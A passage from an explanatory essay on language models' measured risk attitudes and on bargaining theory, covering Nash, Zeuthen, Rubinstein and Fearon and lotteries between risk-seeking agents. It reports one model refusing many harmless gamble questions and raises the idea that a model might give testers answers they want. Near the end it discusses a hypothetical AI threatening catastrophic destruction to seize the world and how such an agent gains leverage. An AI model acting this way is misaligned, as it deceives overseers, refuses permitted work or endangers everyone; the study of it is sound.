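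To see how attitudes have changed, Mikaelson and colleagues gave the token game to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. In the running model, 7.57 corresponds to an exponent k of about 0.7. The trend was less regular among the smaller models. GPT-4.1 mini, at 10.02, was slightly risk-seeking, while GPT-5.4 nano, at 7.06, was more cautious than GPT-4.1. All sizes of GPT-5.6 were within about half a token of risk neutrality.

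They also checked whether irrelevant changes to the question affected the answers of four leading models. They reworded it in 37 ways, added 31 different irrelevant sentences, and varied the layout and the order of the options. The answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. The paper's text calls Claude Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but the numbers in its table measure variation, so Claude Opus 5 is the least stable.

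### Larger stakes and other beneficiaries

The token game used one small gamble, but another test had six models consider gambles with average payouts from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble offered an even chance of half or one and a half times its average, so the largest paid either $5 million or $15 million. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at all stakes. The other four models grew more cautious as the stakes rose.

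| Model | Share of the average payout given up for certainty at $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

These results don't fit any single exponent, because an agent with utility r^k and no other money would give up the same share at every scale (about 7% if k = 1/2). They don't fit CARA either, because a CARA agent that gave up 5% of the $10 gamble would give up almost half of the $10 million one. The models fall somewhere between these two families. At $10 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are slightly more cautious than Bernoulli's logarithmic agent, which would give up 13%.

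Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the models become more cautious as the stakes rise. The models may be copying people, who do the same when more money is at stake, or their safety training may have taught them to be careful with important decisions. In either case, a developer who tests a model with $1,000 may misjudge how cautious it will be with a pension fund.

A model's choices can also depend on who benefits. In the next test, all nine models played the token game for themselves, for a human and for another AI system. The table shows their certainty equivalents in tokens, where about 9.5 again indicates risk neutrality.

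| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |

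Five models' caution depended on who would receive the payout, and all five were most cautious for a human. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 would give up about a fifth of the average payout to spare a person the gamble. Claude Opus 5 was more careful with its own tokens than with another AI system's, while Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick were more careful with the other system's. Llama 4 Maverick's certainty equivalent of 10.44 for itself is the most risk-seeking result in the table, but it corresponds to an exponent k of only about 1.1. An agent with k = 10 would have a certainty equivalent of 18.7 and would gamble on every question.

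The researchers then told the models that the tokens would determine something else, such as how many extra processor cores the AI system received, how strongly it would be steered towards helpful behaviour, or how much money the human got. Eight of the nine models responded, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Twenty of the 42 usable comparisons showed a reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious.

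### Why newer models are closer to neutral

Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are closer to risk-neutral because they calculate the gamble's average payout and act on it. This would also explain why irrelevant changes affect them less, since the wording of the question doesn't change the average. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering or see the options side by side, both of which make the calculation easier.

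The older models' written reasoning suggests that most could already do the arithmetic. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using two other AI models to classify 13,538 answers in which a model had chosen the option with the lower average. For most models, at least 93% of these answers stated an average, which was rarely wrong. But older models more often based their choice on the story in the question rather than the average. Among answers that followed the average, the share that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This evidence is indirect because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice.

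Claude Opus 5 is the main exception among the newer models. In one scenario, an AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. Claude Opus 5 chose the 14, although the gamble averages 45, and explained that it did not value independence for its own sake. This choice would suggest extreme risk aversion if more independence were always better, but Claude Opus 5 may not prefer more of it. When the sure option was 34 instead of 14, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the average of 45 and gambled.

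Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused every question about tokens for itself, even when the tokens stood for nothing. Its refusals seem to have depended heavily on wording. It refused the scenario about independent decisions 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

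The explanation also doesn't fully account for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was almost perfectly risk-neutral with tokens but gave up 8% of the average payout at $10 million, even though the question stated the average. A model that follows the average in one setting may not do so in another.

### Danger ratings and poker

Coin-flip questions make the average payoff easy to calculate, but two studies from July 2026 used tasks in which the models had to judge the odds themselves. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through hidden wind, deciding how urgently patients need care, and investing a portfolio. Each model completed 100 trials of each task. In each trial, it rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious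 to aggressive. They counted a model as bolder than another if it acted more aggressively at the same danger rating.

Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest across all three tasks, though five models are a small sample. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task had no statistically significant relation to the order in either of the other tasks. The models also resembled one another more than the people did.

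The danger ratings are also hard to compare because each model uses the scale differently. If two models make the same decision in the same situation, but one rates the danger at 70 and the other at 50, the first will appear bolder. The patient task also penalised underestimating urgency more than overestimating it, so even a risk-neutral model would lean towards caution.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker, at tables of six. They measured how often each model entered a hand, meaning that it chose to put in chips before the shared cards appeared. In 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro entered about 18% of hands and GPT-5.4 about 45%, with the other four in between. When the six models played one another, Gemini entered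 fewer hands and GPT-5.4 more, while the others did not change significantly.

At the mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini won 8%, compared with about 17% each when they played copies of themselves. This shows that cautious models left many pots to a bolder rival. Bolder play wasn't necessarily more profitable, because a player can win many small pots and still lose chips overall.

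The researchers also raised the compulsory bets from 10 chips to as many as 200, while each player still started with 1,000. Most models entered fewer hands, while GPT-5.4 mainly raised less and Gemini barely changed. In a separate test, one model started with 500 or 100 chips against opponents with full stacks, and most models again became more cautious. The survival model predicts this for an agent with a small budget and many rounds ahead. However, ten sessions per condition are not much evidence, and the best poker strategy also changes with the number of chips.

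A model that enters fewer poker hands doesn't necessarily have a more concave utility function. Even a risk-neutral player should fold bad cards, so a low entry rate may reflect good play or a poor estimate of the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro was among the most cautious models at poker but close to risk-neutral in the token game.

### Small chances and real stakes

The Rethink Priorities benchmark used only gambles with even odds, so it did not test the small chances of enormous gains that make some agents dangerous. Suppose one agent values every dollar equally, while another does so up to $100 million and places no value on any more. Both would be exactly risk-neutral in every test described above. But suppose they can choose between $1 million for sure and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 billion. The first agent values the gamble at $10 million and takes it, while the second values it at $100,000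 and takes the sure million.

The benchmark could also miss an agent that transforms probabilities, like the ones Buchak describes. If the agent treats an even chance as an even chance but a one-in-a-million chance as one in a thousand, it will look risk-neutral in the benchmark and still accept very bad long-shot bets. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that tests using even odds may miss such distortions, and they recommend testing very small chances of extreme outcomes.

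The stakes were also mostly hypothetical. No model received the dollars or the processor cores, and a model's answers about an imaginary gamble may not predict its behavior when it controls real resources. A model with goals of its own might give the answers it expected its testers to like, which limits how far another agent could rely on such tests to verify the model's preferences.

Even if the answers reflect what a model would do, a mildly risk-averse agent may still take long shots. An agent with the exponent of about 0.7 that fits GPT-4.1's answers would stake a billionth of all resources on a one-in-two-million chance of getting everything.

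## How risk attitudes change who gets what

Even an agent that would never stake everything on a long shot takes a small risk when it turns down an offer, and its attitude to that risk affects the terms it can get. Suppose A and B are dividing a stock of resources, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If A is risk-neutral and B is risk-averse, with square-root utility, the most widely used theory of bargaining gives A two thirds of the stock, even though the division involves no risk.

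### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash published that theory in 1950. His solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains in utility over the disagreement point. Here both agents get zero utility from disagreement, so if A's share is x, the product is x × √(1 − x). The product is largest when A gets two thirds, where it equals 0.385. An even split gives 0.354, and 90% for A gives 0.285.

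Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The agents should not settle on one division if another would be better for both. Agents in identical positions should get equal utility. Removing options that the agents would not have chosen should not change the division, and neither should rescaling an agent's utility. He proved that only maximizing the product of the agents' gains meets all four conditions. Maximizing the sum would fail the last one, because multiplying B's utilities by seven would give B a larger share.

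If A has exponent a and B has exponent b, both at most 1, the product is x^a × (1 − x)^b. Moving a little more of the stock to A raises A's utility by a proportion a/x per unit and lowers B's by b/(1 − x). The product is largest where these are equal, which gives A a share of

x = a / (a + b).

A risk-neutral agent gets 53% against an agent with exponent 0.9, 67% against one with 0.5, and 80% against one with 0.25. The formula fails for exponents above 1, because the agents may then do better with a lottery than with any fixed split. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (Zhang and Zhang, 2014) calculates that an agent with squared utility would get two thirds against an agent with linear utility, but this holds only if they cannot use a lottery.

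An agent's existing wealth can also affect its share. If the stock is $100, the square-root agent gets $33 when it starts with nothing, but almost $50 if it has $1,000 in savings, because its utility is nearly linear between $1,000 and $1,100. So of two agents with this utility function, the poorer one gets worse terms. A CARA agent's share doesn't depend on its savings, but it does depend on the size of the stock. With α = 0.01, it would get about $44 of $100 when bargaining with a risk-neutral agent, but only about $921 of $1 million. At $921, its utility is already within a hundredth of a percent of its upper bound, so more money would add almost nothing.

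The disagreement point can also be a fight. If A and B would each win the whole stock with probability 1/2, B, with its square-root utility, values the fight at a quarter of the stock, so both agents prefer a deal that gives A between 50% and 75%. The Nash solution gives A 63%. Two risk-neutral agents would gain nothing by agreeing, because a fight that destroys nothing gives each of them half on average. The whole gain from agreeing therefore comes from B's risk aversion, and A gets about half of that gain.

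### Zeuthen's risk limit

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had described in 1930 how negotiators might reach a settlement through a series of concessions. Each agent compares two options. It can accept the other's latest offer, or it can insist on its own demand and risk a conflict. Its risk limit is the highest probability of conflict it will accept rather than concede:

risk limit = (utility of own demand − utility of the other's offer) / (utility of own demand − utility of disagreement).

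Suppose one agent demands everything, the other offers half, and disagreement would leave the first with nothing. The first agent's risk limit is then 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 29% for k = 0.5, 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 2. In Zeuthen's account, the agent with the lower risk limit concedes next, by enough to make the other agent's limit the lower one. The table shows this process for a risk-neutral agent A and an agent B with square-root utility, starting from demands of 80% each.

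| A demands | B offers A | A's risk limit | B's risk limit | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 75% | 50% | B |
| 80% | 55% | 31% | 33% | A |
| 75% | 55% | 27% | 25% | B |
| 75% | 60% | 20% | 21% | A |
| 70% | 60% | 14% | 13% | B |

B's first concession is very large, because B has to offer A at least 51% before A has any reason to move. The two proposals then converge on giving A two thirds, which is the Nash solution.

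John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that this always happens. Write P for A's proposal and Q for B's, and set the utility of disagreement to zero. A's risk limit is 1 − u_A(Q)/u_A(P), and B's is 1 − u_B(P)/u_B(Q). A's limit is therefore lower exactly when u_A(Q) × u_B(Q) is larger than u_A(P) × u_B(P). This means the agent that must concede is always the one whose proposal has the smaller Nash product. Each concession replaces that proposal with one that has a larger product, so the process can stop only at the maximum.

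Zeuthen's rule is less convincing as an explanation of why agents concede. A risk limit measures how much danger an agent can tolerate, but not how much it faces. If B thinks there is only a 10% chance that A will hold firm, a limit of 50% gives B no reason to concede. Each agent also has a reason to pretend to be less risk-averse than it is.

### Alternating offers with a chance of breakdown

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein proposed a more explicit model, in which two agents take turns making offers until one accepts. In his version, refusing an offer delays agreement. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which uses the game as a benchmark for language models, notes that the game leads to essentially the same division as Nash's rule. In 1986 Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky examined a second version, in which each refusal has a fixed chance of ending the negotiations for good.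 Every refusal is therefore a gamble, so this version bears most directly on risk attitudes.

Suppose the chance of breakdown after a refusal is 10%, and breakdown leaves both agents with nothing. A needs to offer B only as much as the gamble of refusing is worth to B. If B could expect a share s in the next round, refusing gives it a 90% chance of s. With its square-root utility, B values that as much as a certain 0.81s, while risk-neutral A would value the same chance at 0.9s. Refusing therefore reduces the value of a prospective share by 19% for B and 10% for A.

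Each agent's best offer depends on what the other would offer next, so we have to solve for both at once. If A makes the first offer, it keeps 70% and B accepts. If B makes the first offer, A gets 63%. With a 1% chance of breakdown, the two figures are 67.0% and 66.3%, so A gets about two thirds either way and going first gives almost no advantage. The two offers always have equal Nash products and lie on either side of the split that maximizes the product. They converge on that split as the chance of breakdown shrinks.

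The model avoids the objection to Zeuthen because B no longer has to guess how stubborn A is. Both know the chance of breakdown, and B gives way because even a small chance is worse for B than for A. But the model assumes that both agents know each other's utility functions and neither can affect the chance of breakdown. Rasmusen drops the second assumption in a model where tougher bargaining wins a larger share but makes breakdown more likely. The agent with the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which moves otherwise equal agents towards an even split.

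### When risk aversion is an advantage

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when two agents divide something riskless, replacing one with a more risk-averse agent never makes its opponent worse off under the Nash solution, and usually makes the opponent better off. This holds beyond the square-root case. Here, one agent is more risk-averse than another if its utility is a concave function of the other's. At the old division, a little more of the stock raises the new agent's utility by a smaller proportion than it raised the original agent's, so shifting some to the opponent increases the product that the Nash solution maximizes.

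Roth (1986) observes in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that all the standard solutions and Rubinstein's game agree on the direction of the effect. Roth (1989) derives the results for Nash's rule and Rubinstein's game in a unified way in *Risk Aversion and the Relationship between Nash's Solution and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*. The size of the effect is less settled. Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each agent should get the same fraction of the most utility it could hope for, which gives risk-neutral A 62% against square-root B.

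*Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues for maximising the sum of those fractions instead, which would give A 75%. It derives this rule from standard conditions plus two meant to capture rational attitudes to risk. In one of its examples, two agents want a single item and can draw lots for it only with a device that may destroy it. Giving the item to one agent outright makes the product zero, so under Nash's rule they would use the device even if it almost always destroyed the item, whereas the summing rule would have one agent get the item outright. But small differences in risk attitude can change the split a lot under the summing rule. A risk-neutral agent facing one with exponent 0.9 would get 65%, compared with 53% under Nash's rule.

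The theorem covers only riskless agreements. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) found that risk aversion can be an advantage if an agreement might leave an agent worse off than no agreement would, because the agent then needs better terms before it will sign.

For example, suppose A and B are dividing 100 lottery tickets. The holder of the winning ticket gets $16 and the other agent gets $4. If they fail to agree, each gets a fixed payment. Neither has any other money. A is risk-neutral and B has square-root utility, as before.

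| Payment to each if they disagree | A's tickets under the Nash solution | B's tickets |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| $4 | 50% | 50% |
| $9 | 46% | 54% |

If each agent gets $1 without an agreement, even the loser of the draw, who receives $4, is better off agreeing, and B gets fewer tickets because it is risk-averse. If each gets $4 without an agreement, the only possible payoffs are $4 and $16, and with no amount in between, the agents' risk attitudes make no difference. If each gets $9 without an agreement, the loser ends up worse off for having agreed. B's square-root utility puts $9 exactly halfway between $4 and $16, so B will refuse anything less than half the tickets, while A will accept as few as 42%.

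Similarly, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, found that people who bore the risk in a negotiation extracted a premium for it. One player negotiated a fixed payment, and the other received whatever was left of a pot whose size depended on chance. An AI system that agreed to share in the uncertain profits of a joint project would be in the second player's position.

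Agents that dislike risk as such, like the ones Buchak describes, are a harder case. In *On Risk Aversion And Bargaining Outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2000) study Yaari's dual theory, in which an agent values every dollar equally but transforms probabilities. They find that such an agent's risk aversion does not affect its share of a riskless agreement, under either Nash's rule or alternating offers. Risk aversion matters only when the outcome is random, in which case it increases the agent's share.

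This seems to depend on refusals causing delay. If each refusal instead carries a 10% chance of breakdown, an agent with the risk function g(p) = p² values a 90% chance of a share at 81% of that share, as the square-root agent does, so it should concede exactly as much.

### Experiments with people

Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker tested the predictions in three experiments, reported in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (working paper 1985, journal article 1988). They measured each participant's attitude to risk with choices such as $5 for sure or a lottery over $16 and $4. Then they paired more cautious participants with less cautious ones and had each pair bargain over lottery tickets, much as A and B do in the table above. Each pair played two games, one in which the payment for disagreement was larger than the smaller prize and one in which it was less. Because the same two people played both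 games, a difference in negotiating skill could not explain a change in terms from one game to the other.

In theory, the more cautious player should do better in the game where the lottery could turn out worse than disagreement. The results supported this, though only modestly according to the working paper. Whether the players knew the value of each other's prizes had a larger effect than risk attitudes did, even though the theory treats it as irrelevant.

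Roth describes earlier experiments that had isolated this influence by giving each player only two possible payoffs, so that risk attitudes could not matter. In one experiment, one player could win $20 and the other $5. Any theory that uses only the players' utilities predicts that they will divide the lottery tickets evenly. They did so when the $5 player did not know about the $20 prize. When the $5 player did know, many pairs gave that player 80% of the tickets, which equalised the average winnings. Up to a third of pairs failed to agree, most often when the $5 player knew both prizes but did not realise that the $20 player didn't.

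These experiments are weak evidence about large stakes. People with savings should be nearly risk-neutral over sums between $4 and $16, as the square-root agent with $1,000 was, so we expect only small effects. Roth acknowledges that larger prizes might increase these effects.

### Language-model negotiators

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured a language model's attitude to risk and then checked whether it predicted the model's share of a bargain. The nearest is *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), in which agents running on Llama-3.3-70B choose where to forage near a predator, first alone and then in pairs. Alone, they picked safer places than people did (a fitted risk preference of 0.65, against 0.74 for people) and differed much less from one another (a standard deviation of 0.19, against 0.33). The researchers then instructed the agents to adopt different attitudes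 to risk. But the pairs were choosing a place to forage, which is a different task from dividing a stock.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models on risk and bargaining separately. In the risk task, a player earns money for each box it opens but loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. With 100 boxes, an agent with exponent k should open 100 × k/(1 + k) of them, which is also the percentage that Nash's rule would give it against a risk-neutral opponent. DeepSeek and Qwen mostly opened 50, the risk-neutral number, while GPT and Llama were more cautious than people.

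In the bargaining task, the models responded to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. This task cannot test the theory, because a player who refuses gets nothing for certain, so an agent that cares only about money should accept any positive amount, whatever its attitude to risk. All the models except DeepSeek would accept less than people did. This seems to fit the theory for GPT and Llama but not for Qwen, but it isn't evidence for or against the theory.

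Other researchers have told models what risk attitude to adopt. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models acting as auctioneers set a reserve price, the lowest price at which they would sell. A higher reserve may bring in more money but makes the item more likely to go unsold, so setting one resembles holding out in a negotiation. Models told to seek risk set higher reserves, as the theory would suggest, but models told to avoid risk set about the same reserves as models given no instruction.

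*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. It tested models in sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whether you are cautious or bold. Yet models told to be risk-averse bid 4.71 too low on average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid 8.40 too high when told to seek risk. The models seem to have acted out caution or boldness even though a change in their utility function would not have changed the best bid. In bargaining, a model told to be risk-averse might likewise accept a poor offer because that sounds cautious, without weighing the chance of breakdown.

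Ordinary negotiating habits can also look like risk aversion. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models tend to make generous offers that the other side is likely to accept, while people aim more for fairness. Models based on GPT-4o still earned about as much as people did. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that models could work out what the other side valued but made poor use of it. Opening offers influenced the models' final agreements far more than their assigned utilities did. If the same is true of risk attitudes, a bold opening offer could affect the agreement more than a risk-tolerant utility function.

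The person who instructs an agent also affects the outcome. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used car. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Everyone earned a bonus for the surplus their agents obtained, which was meant to keep personal differences such as risk aversion from affecting the results. The outcomes still varied at least as much as when people haggled directly, and the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation. The agents had no information about those characteristics beyond what the instructions conveyed.

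Nash's rule predicts that GPT-4.1 would get 41% of a riskless stock when bargaining with a risk-neutral agent such as GPT-5.6, if GPT-4.1 bargained with the exponent of about 0.7 that fits its choices in the Rethink Priorities token game. Claude Opus 5's choices with a human's tokens fit an exponent of about 0.75. If it bargained with the same caution, it would get about 43% for the person it represented.

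## When no fixed split is acceptable: lotteries and conditional transfers

Two risk-seeking agents may both reject every fixed division of a prize because each would rather gamble on winning all of it. The best-known model of why wars happen does not cover this case.

### Fearon's bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two states fight when both know they will lose something by fighting. Suppose they have $100 to divide, or can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting leaves each with $30 on average, so if they are risk-neutral, both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. Risk aversion widens this bargaining range.

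Fearon proves that a bargaining range always exists if there is a true probability p that A would win a war, the prize can be divided in any proportion, and neither side is risk-seeking. If the whole prize has utility 1, war gives A a utility of p minus the cost of fighting. Suppose A instead gets a share p of the prize and B gets the rest. A's utility from that share is exactly p if A is risk-neutral and at least p if A is risk-averse, so A prefers the division to war. The same reasoning applies to B.

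The argument fails for a risk-seeking agent, which gets a utility of less than p from a share p. With k = 2, half the prize has a utility of 1/4, while an even chance of the whole prize has a utility of 1/2. Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps accepting gambles that will probably destroy the state. He allows that Hitler may have been like this, but doubts that many leaders have been, because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. That is weak evidence about an AI system whose attitude to risk came from its training.

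*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of lecture notes, works through Fearon's model with the utility function r^k, where r is a nation's share. In its example, nation 1 has a 40% chance of winning, and war reduces each nation's utility by 0.2. If k = 1/2 for both nations, they both prefer peace when nation 1 gets between 4% and 84%. The range shrinks to 20–60% at k = 1 and 34–46% at k = 1.5. At k = 2, no division is acceptable to both. Mildly risk-seeking agents, such as those with k = 1.5, can therefore still agree on a fixed split if fighting would reduce their utility enough.

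Suppose a fight destroys some fraction of the prize and the winner takes the rest. If nothing is destroyed, two agents with k = 2 and even odds each demand 71% of the prize, for a total of 141%. Destruction reduces both demands in proportion, so they add up to no more than the prize only if the fight would destroy at least 29% of it. If one agent has a 90% chance of winning, the minimum is 21%. Destroying half the prize is always enough, because even an agent certain to win would then demand no more than half.

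The demands would be much smaller if current language models had the same attitude to risk when bargaining as when answering questions about gambles. Two agents with the attitude of Llama 4 Maverick, the most risk-seeking model in the Rethink Priorities token game, would each demand 52% of a prize to forgo a fight they had an even chance of winning. They could agree on a fixed split if a fight would destroy more than about 4% of the prize.

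### Drawing lots for the whole prize

Agents that cannot agree on a fixed split can flip a coin for the intact prize. With k = 2, the coin flip gives each agent a utility of 1/2. If a fight would destroy 10% of the prize, an even chance of winning the remaining 90% has a utility of 1/2 × 0.9², or about 0.41. Both agents have the same chance of winning either way, but the winner of a coin flip gets more, so both prefer the flip whenever a fight would destroy any of the prize. If one agent is stronger, the agents can weight the coin to match their odds of winning a fight.

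This works for every exponent, so two agents that know the odds of a fight can find an acceptable lottery without knowing each other's attitude to risk. They need that knowledge only to look for a better agreement, such as a fixed split between two cautious agents.

The table assumes that the two agents have the same exponent and would have even odds in a fight.

| Exponent k | Share each demands if a fight destroys nothing | Destruction needed for a fixed split | A's chances in a draw that both prefer to a fight destroying 10% |
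|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none | 45% to 55% |
| 1.5 | 63% | 21% | 43% to 57% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 40.5% to 59.5% |
| 10 | 93% | 46% | 17% to 83% |
| 100 | 99% | almost 50% | 0.001% to 99.999% |

Greater convexity makes fixed splits harder to agree on and lotteries easier. An agent with k = 10 loses 65% of the utility of victory if it gets only 90% of the prize, so it will accept much worse odds to keep the prize undivided.

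This can make up for a disagreement about who would win. Suppose A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a fight that would destroy 10% of the prize, while B thinks the odds are even. If both are risk-neutral, A will accept a lottery only if it has at least a 63% chance of winning the prize, and B only if it has at least a 45% chance. These add up to more than 100%, so no lottery satisfies both. With k = 2, the minimum chances fall to 57% and 40.5%, so the agents can agree.

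Two risk-seeking agents would prefer a lottery to a fixed split even if they had no way of fighting. A fixed share x gives A a utility of x^k. A probability x of getting everything gives A an expected utility of x, which is larger when k is above 1. B gains for the same reason. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* illustrates this with an imagined society of convex (risk-seeking) people who pool all their money and give it to one person chosen at random.

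*Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (2024) proves a more general version. If an agreement among several agents leaves no way to help one without hurting another, then at most one risk-seeking agent receives anything in each outcome. The paper calls this a jackpot allocation. *Counter-monotonic Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) finds the same preference for jackpots when agents transform probabilities. The agents need a source of randomness unrelated to the resources they are dividing, and each must be able to check that the draw was fair.

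Agents that agree to a lottery don't have to hold it immediately. A commenter on the convex-agents post suggested that two exponential agents might trade normally for a long time, each specialising in what it did best, and then flip a coin weighted by their relative power for everything they had built up. Until the flip, they could look like ordinary trading partners.

### Who gets the better odds

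If two agents with exponents of at least 1 get nothing without an agreement, Nash's rule gives each an even chance of the whole prize. A's utility is its probability of winning, q, and B's is 1 − q, so the product of their utilities is largest when q is 1/2. This holds whichever agent is more risk-seeking, although that agent would get a larger share if the agents could only use fixed splits.

If a fight would damage the prize, the more risk-seeking agent bargains at a disadvantage. Suppose A has k = 2, B is risk-neutral, and a fight at even odds would destroy 20% of the prize. The fight has a utility of 0.32 for A and 0.40 for B. With those utilities as the fallback, Nash's rule gives A a 46% chance in the draw and B 54%. If A had k = 10, its chance would fall to 33%, because it would value a damaged prize so little.

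### A risk-seeking agent and a cautious one

Suppose A has k = 2 and B has k = 1/2, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Among fixed splits, the Nash product is largest when A gets 80% and B gets 20%. But A would like more risk and B would like less, so combining a split with a lottery may suit them better.

In this lottery, A receives a share y with probability q and nothing otherwise, and B receives the rest. A's utility is q × y², and B's is q × √(1 − y) + (1 − q). The product of the two is largest when y is 8/9 and q is 3/4. So three times out of four, A gets 8/9 and B gets 1/9, and otherwise B gets everything.

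| Agreement | A's utility | B's utility | Product | A's certainty equivalent | B's certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets 80% for certain | 0.640 | 0.447 | 0.286 | 80% | 20% |
| A gets 8/9 with probability 75% | 0.593 | 0.500 | 0.296 | 77% | 25% |
| A gets 8/9 with probability 82% | 0.648 | 0.453 | 0.294 | 80.5% | 20.5% |

B always gets something because its first few units of resources matter so much to it. Receiving 1/9 of the prize gives B a third of the utility of the whole prize, but giving up that 1/9 lowers A's utility by only 21% from that of a complete victory. In the second row, the agents' certainty equivalents add up to 102% of the prize because the gamble is worth about 10 percentage points more to A than A's average share of 67%, but only about 8 points less to B than B's average share of 33%.

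The lottery that Nash's rule selects makes B better off than the 80/20 split and A worse off. A lottery can make both agents better off than the split, as in the last row of the table. But reducing A's chance of winning from 82% to 81% lowers A's utility by 1.2% and raises B's by 1.5%, so the product of their utilities increases. It keeps increasing until A's chance falls to 75%.

A might therefore try to rule out lotteries before bargaining begins, even though it likes gambling. It would have no reason to if the agents had already settled on 80/20 and would keep that split unless both agreed to change it. That split would then be the disagreement point, and Nash's rule would select the lottery in the last row, which benefits both agents. In this case, a cautious agent that wants to introduce a lottery can make it acceptable by offering to treat the existing split as a guarantee.

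Risk aversion still puts B at a disadvantage. B gets a third of the prize on average, while a risk-neutral agent in its place would have an even chance of the whole prize, or half on average. Roth and Rothblum found that risk aversion can help an agent when an agreement might leave it worse off than no agreement, but no agreement can do so here because disagreement leaves both agents with nothing.

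A cautious agent B may be unable to satisfy a risk-seeking agent A with a fixed share of the prize. Suppose a fight would destroy nothing and A has a 20% chance of winning it. A then demands at least 45% of the prize and B at least 64%, so no fixed split is acceptable to both. Such a split exists only if A's chance of winning is at least 38%. However, both would rather hold a lottery than fight if the lottery gives A 8/9 of the prize with probability 26% and nothing otherwise. It raises A's utility from 0.20 to 0.205 and B's from 0.80 to 0.827, so both have a reason to avoid the fight even though it would destroy nothing.

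### An offer to the townhouse attacker

The commenter on the townhouse story who proposed a draw supposed that the AI's attack had a one in 8 billion chance of succeeding. The human would offer to generate a random number that gave the AI a one in 7 billion chance of getting the house. Otherwise, the AI would deactivate itself and give back the world. The AI loses everything if either the attack or the draw fails, so it should prefer the draw, which is about 14% more likely to succeed. The human would almost certainly get the world back instead of dying in the vacuum decay.

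Another commenter thought the exponential AI would accept even less to avoid a fight. It would rather have a one in 10^50 chance of taking the universe unopposed than win a fight that destroyed one kilogram of matter. Since each bit of memory doubles its utility, this is true if the kilogram could hold 167 bits. Such an agent cares far more about damage to the prize than about losing what it already has.

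One problem with the offer, raised by a third commenter, is that the AI may no longer have a reason to deactivate itself once it has lost the draw. Another is that if an agent expects others to offer it a draw that matches its odds of a successful attack, it has a reason to improve those odds first. The post makes the related point that an exponential agent can probably always obtain a small chance of conquest by threatening enough destruction at the border.

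### Two friends and a change of fortune

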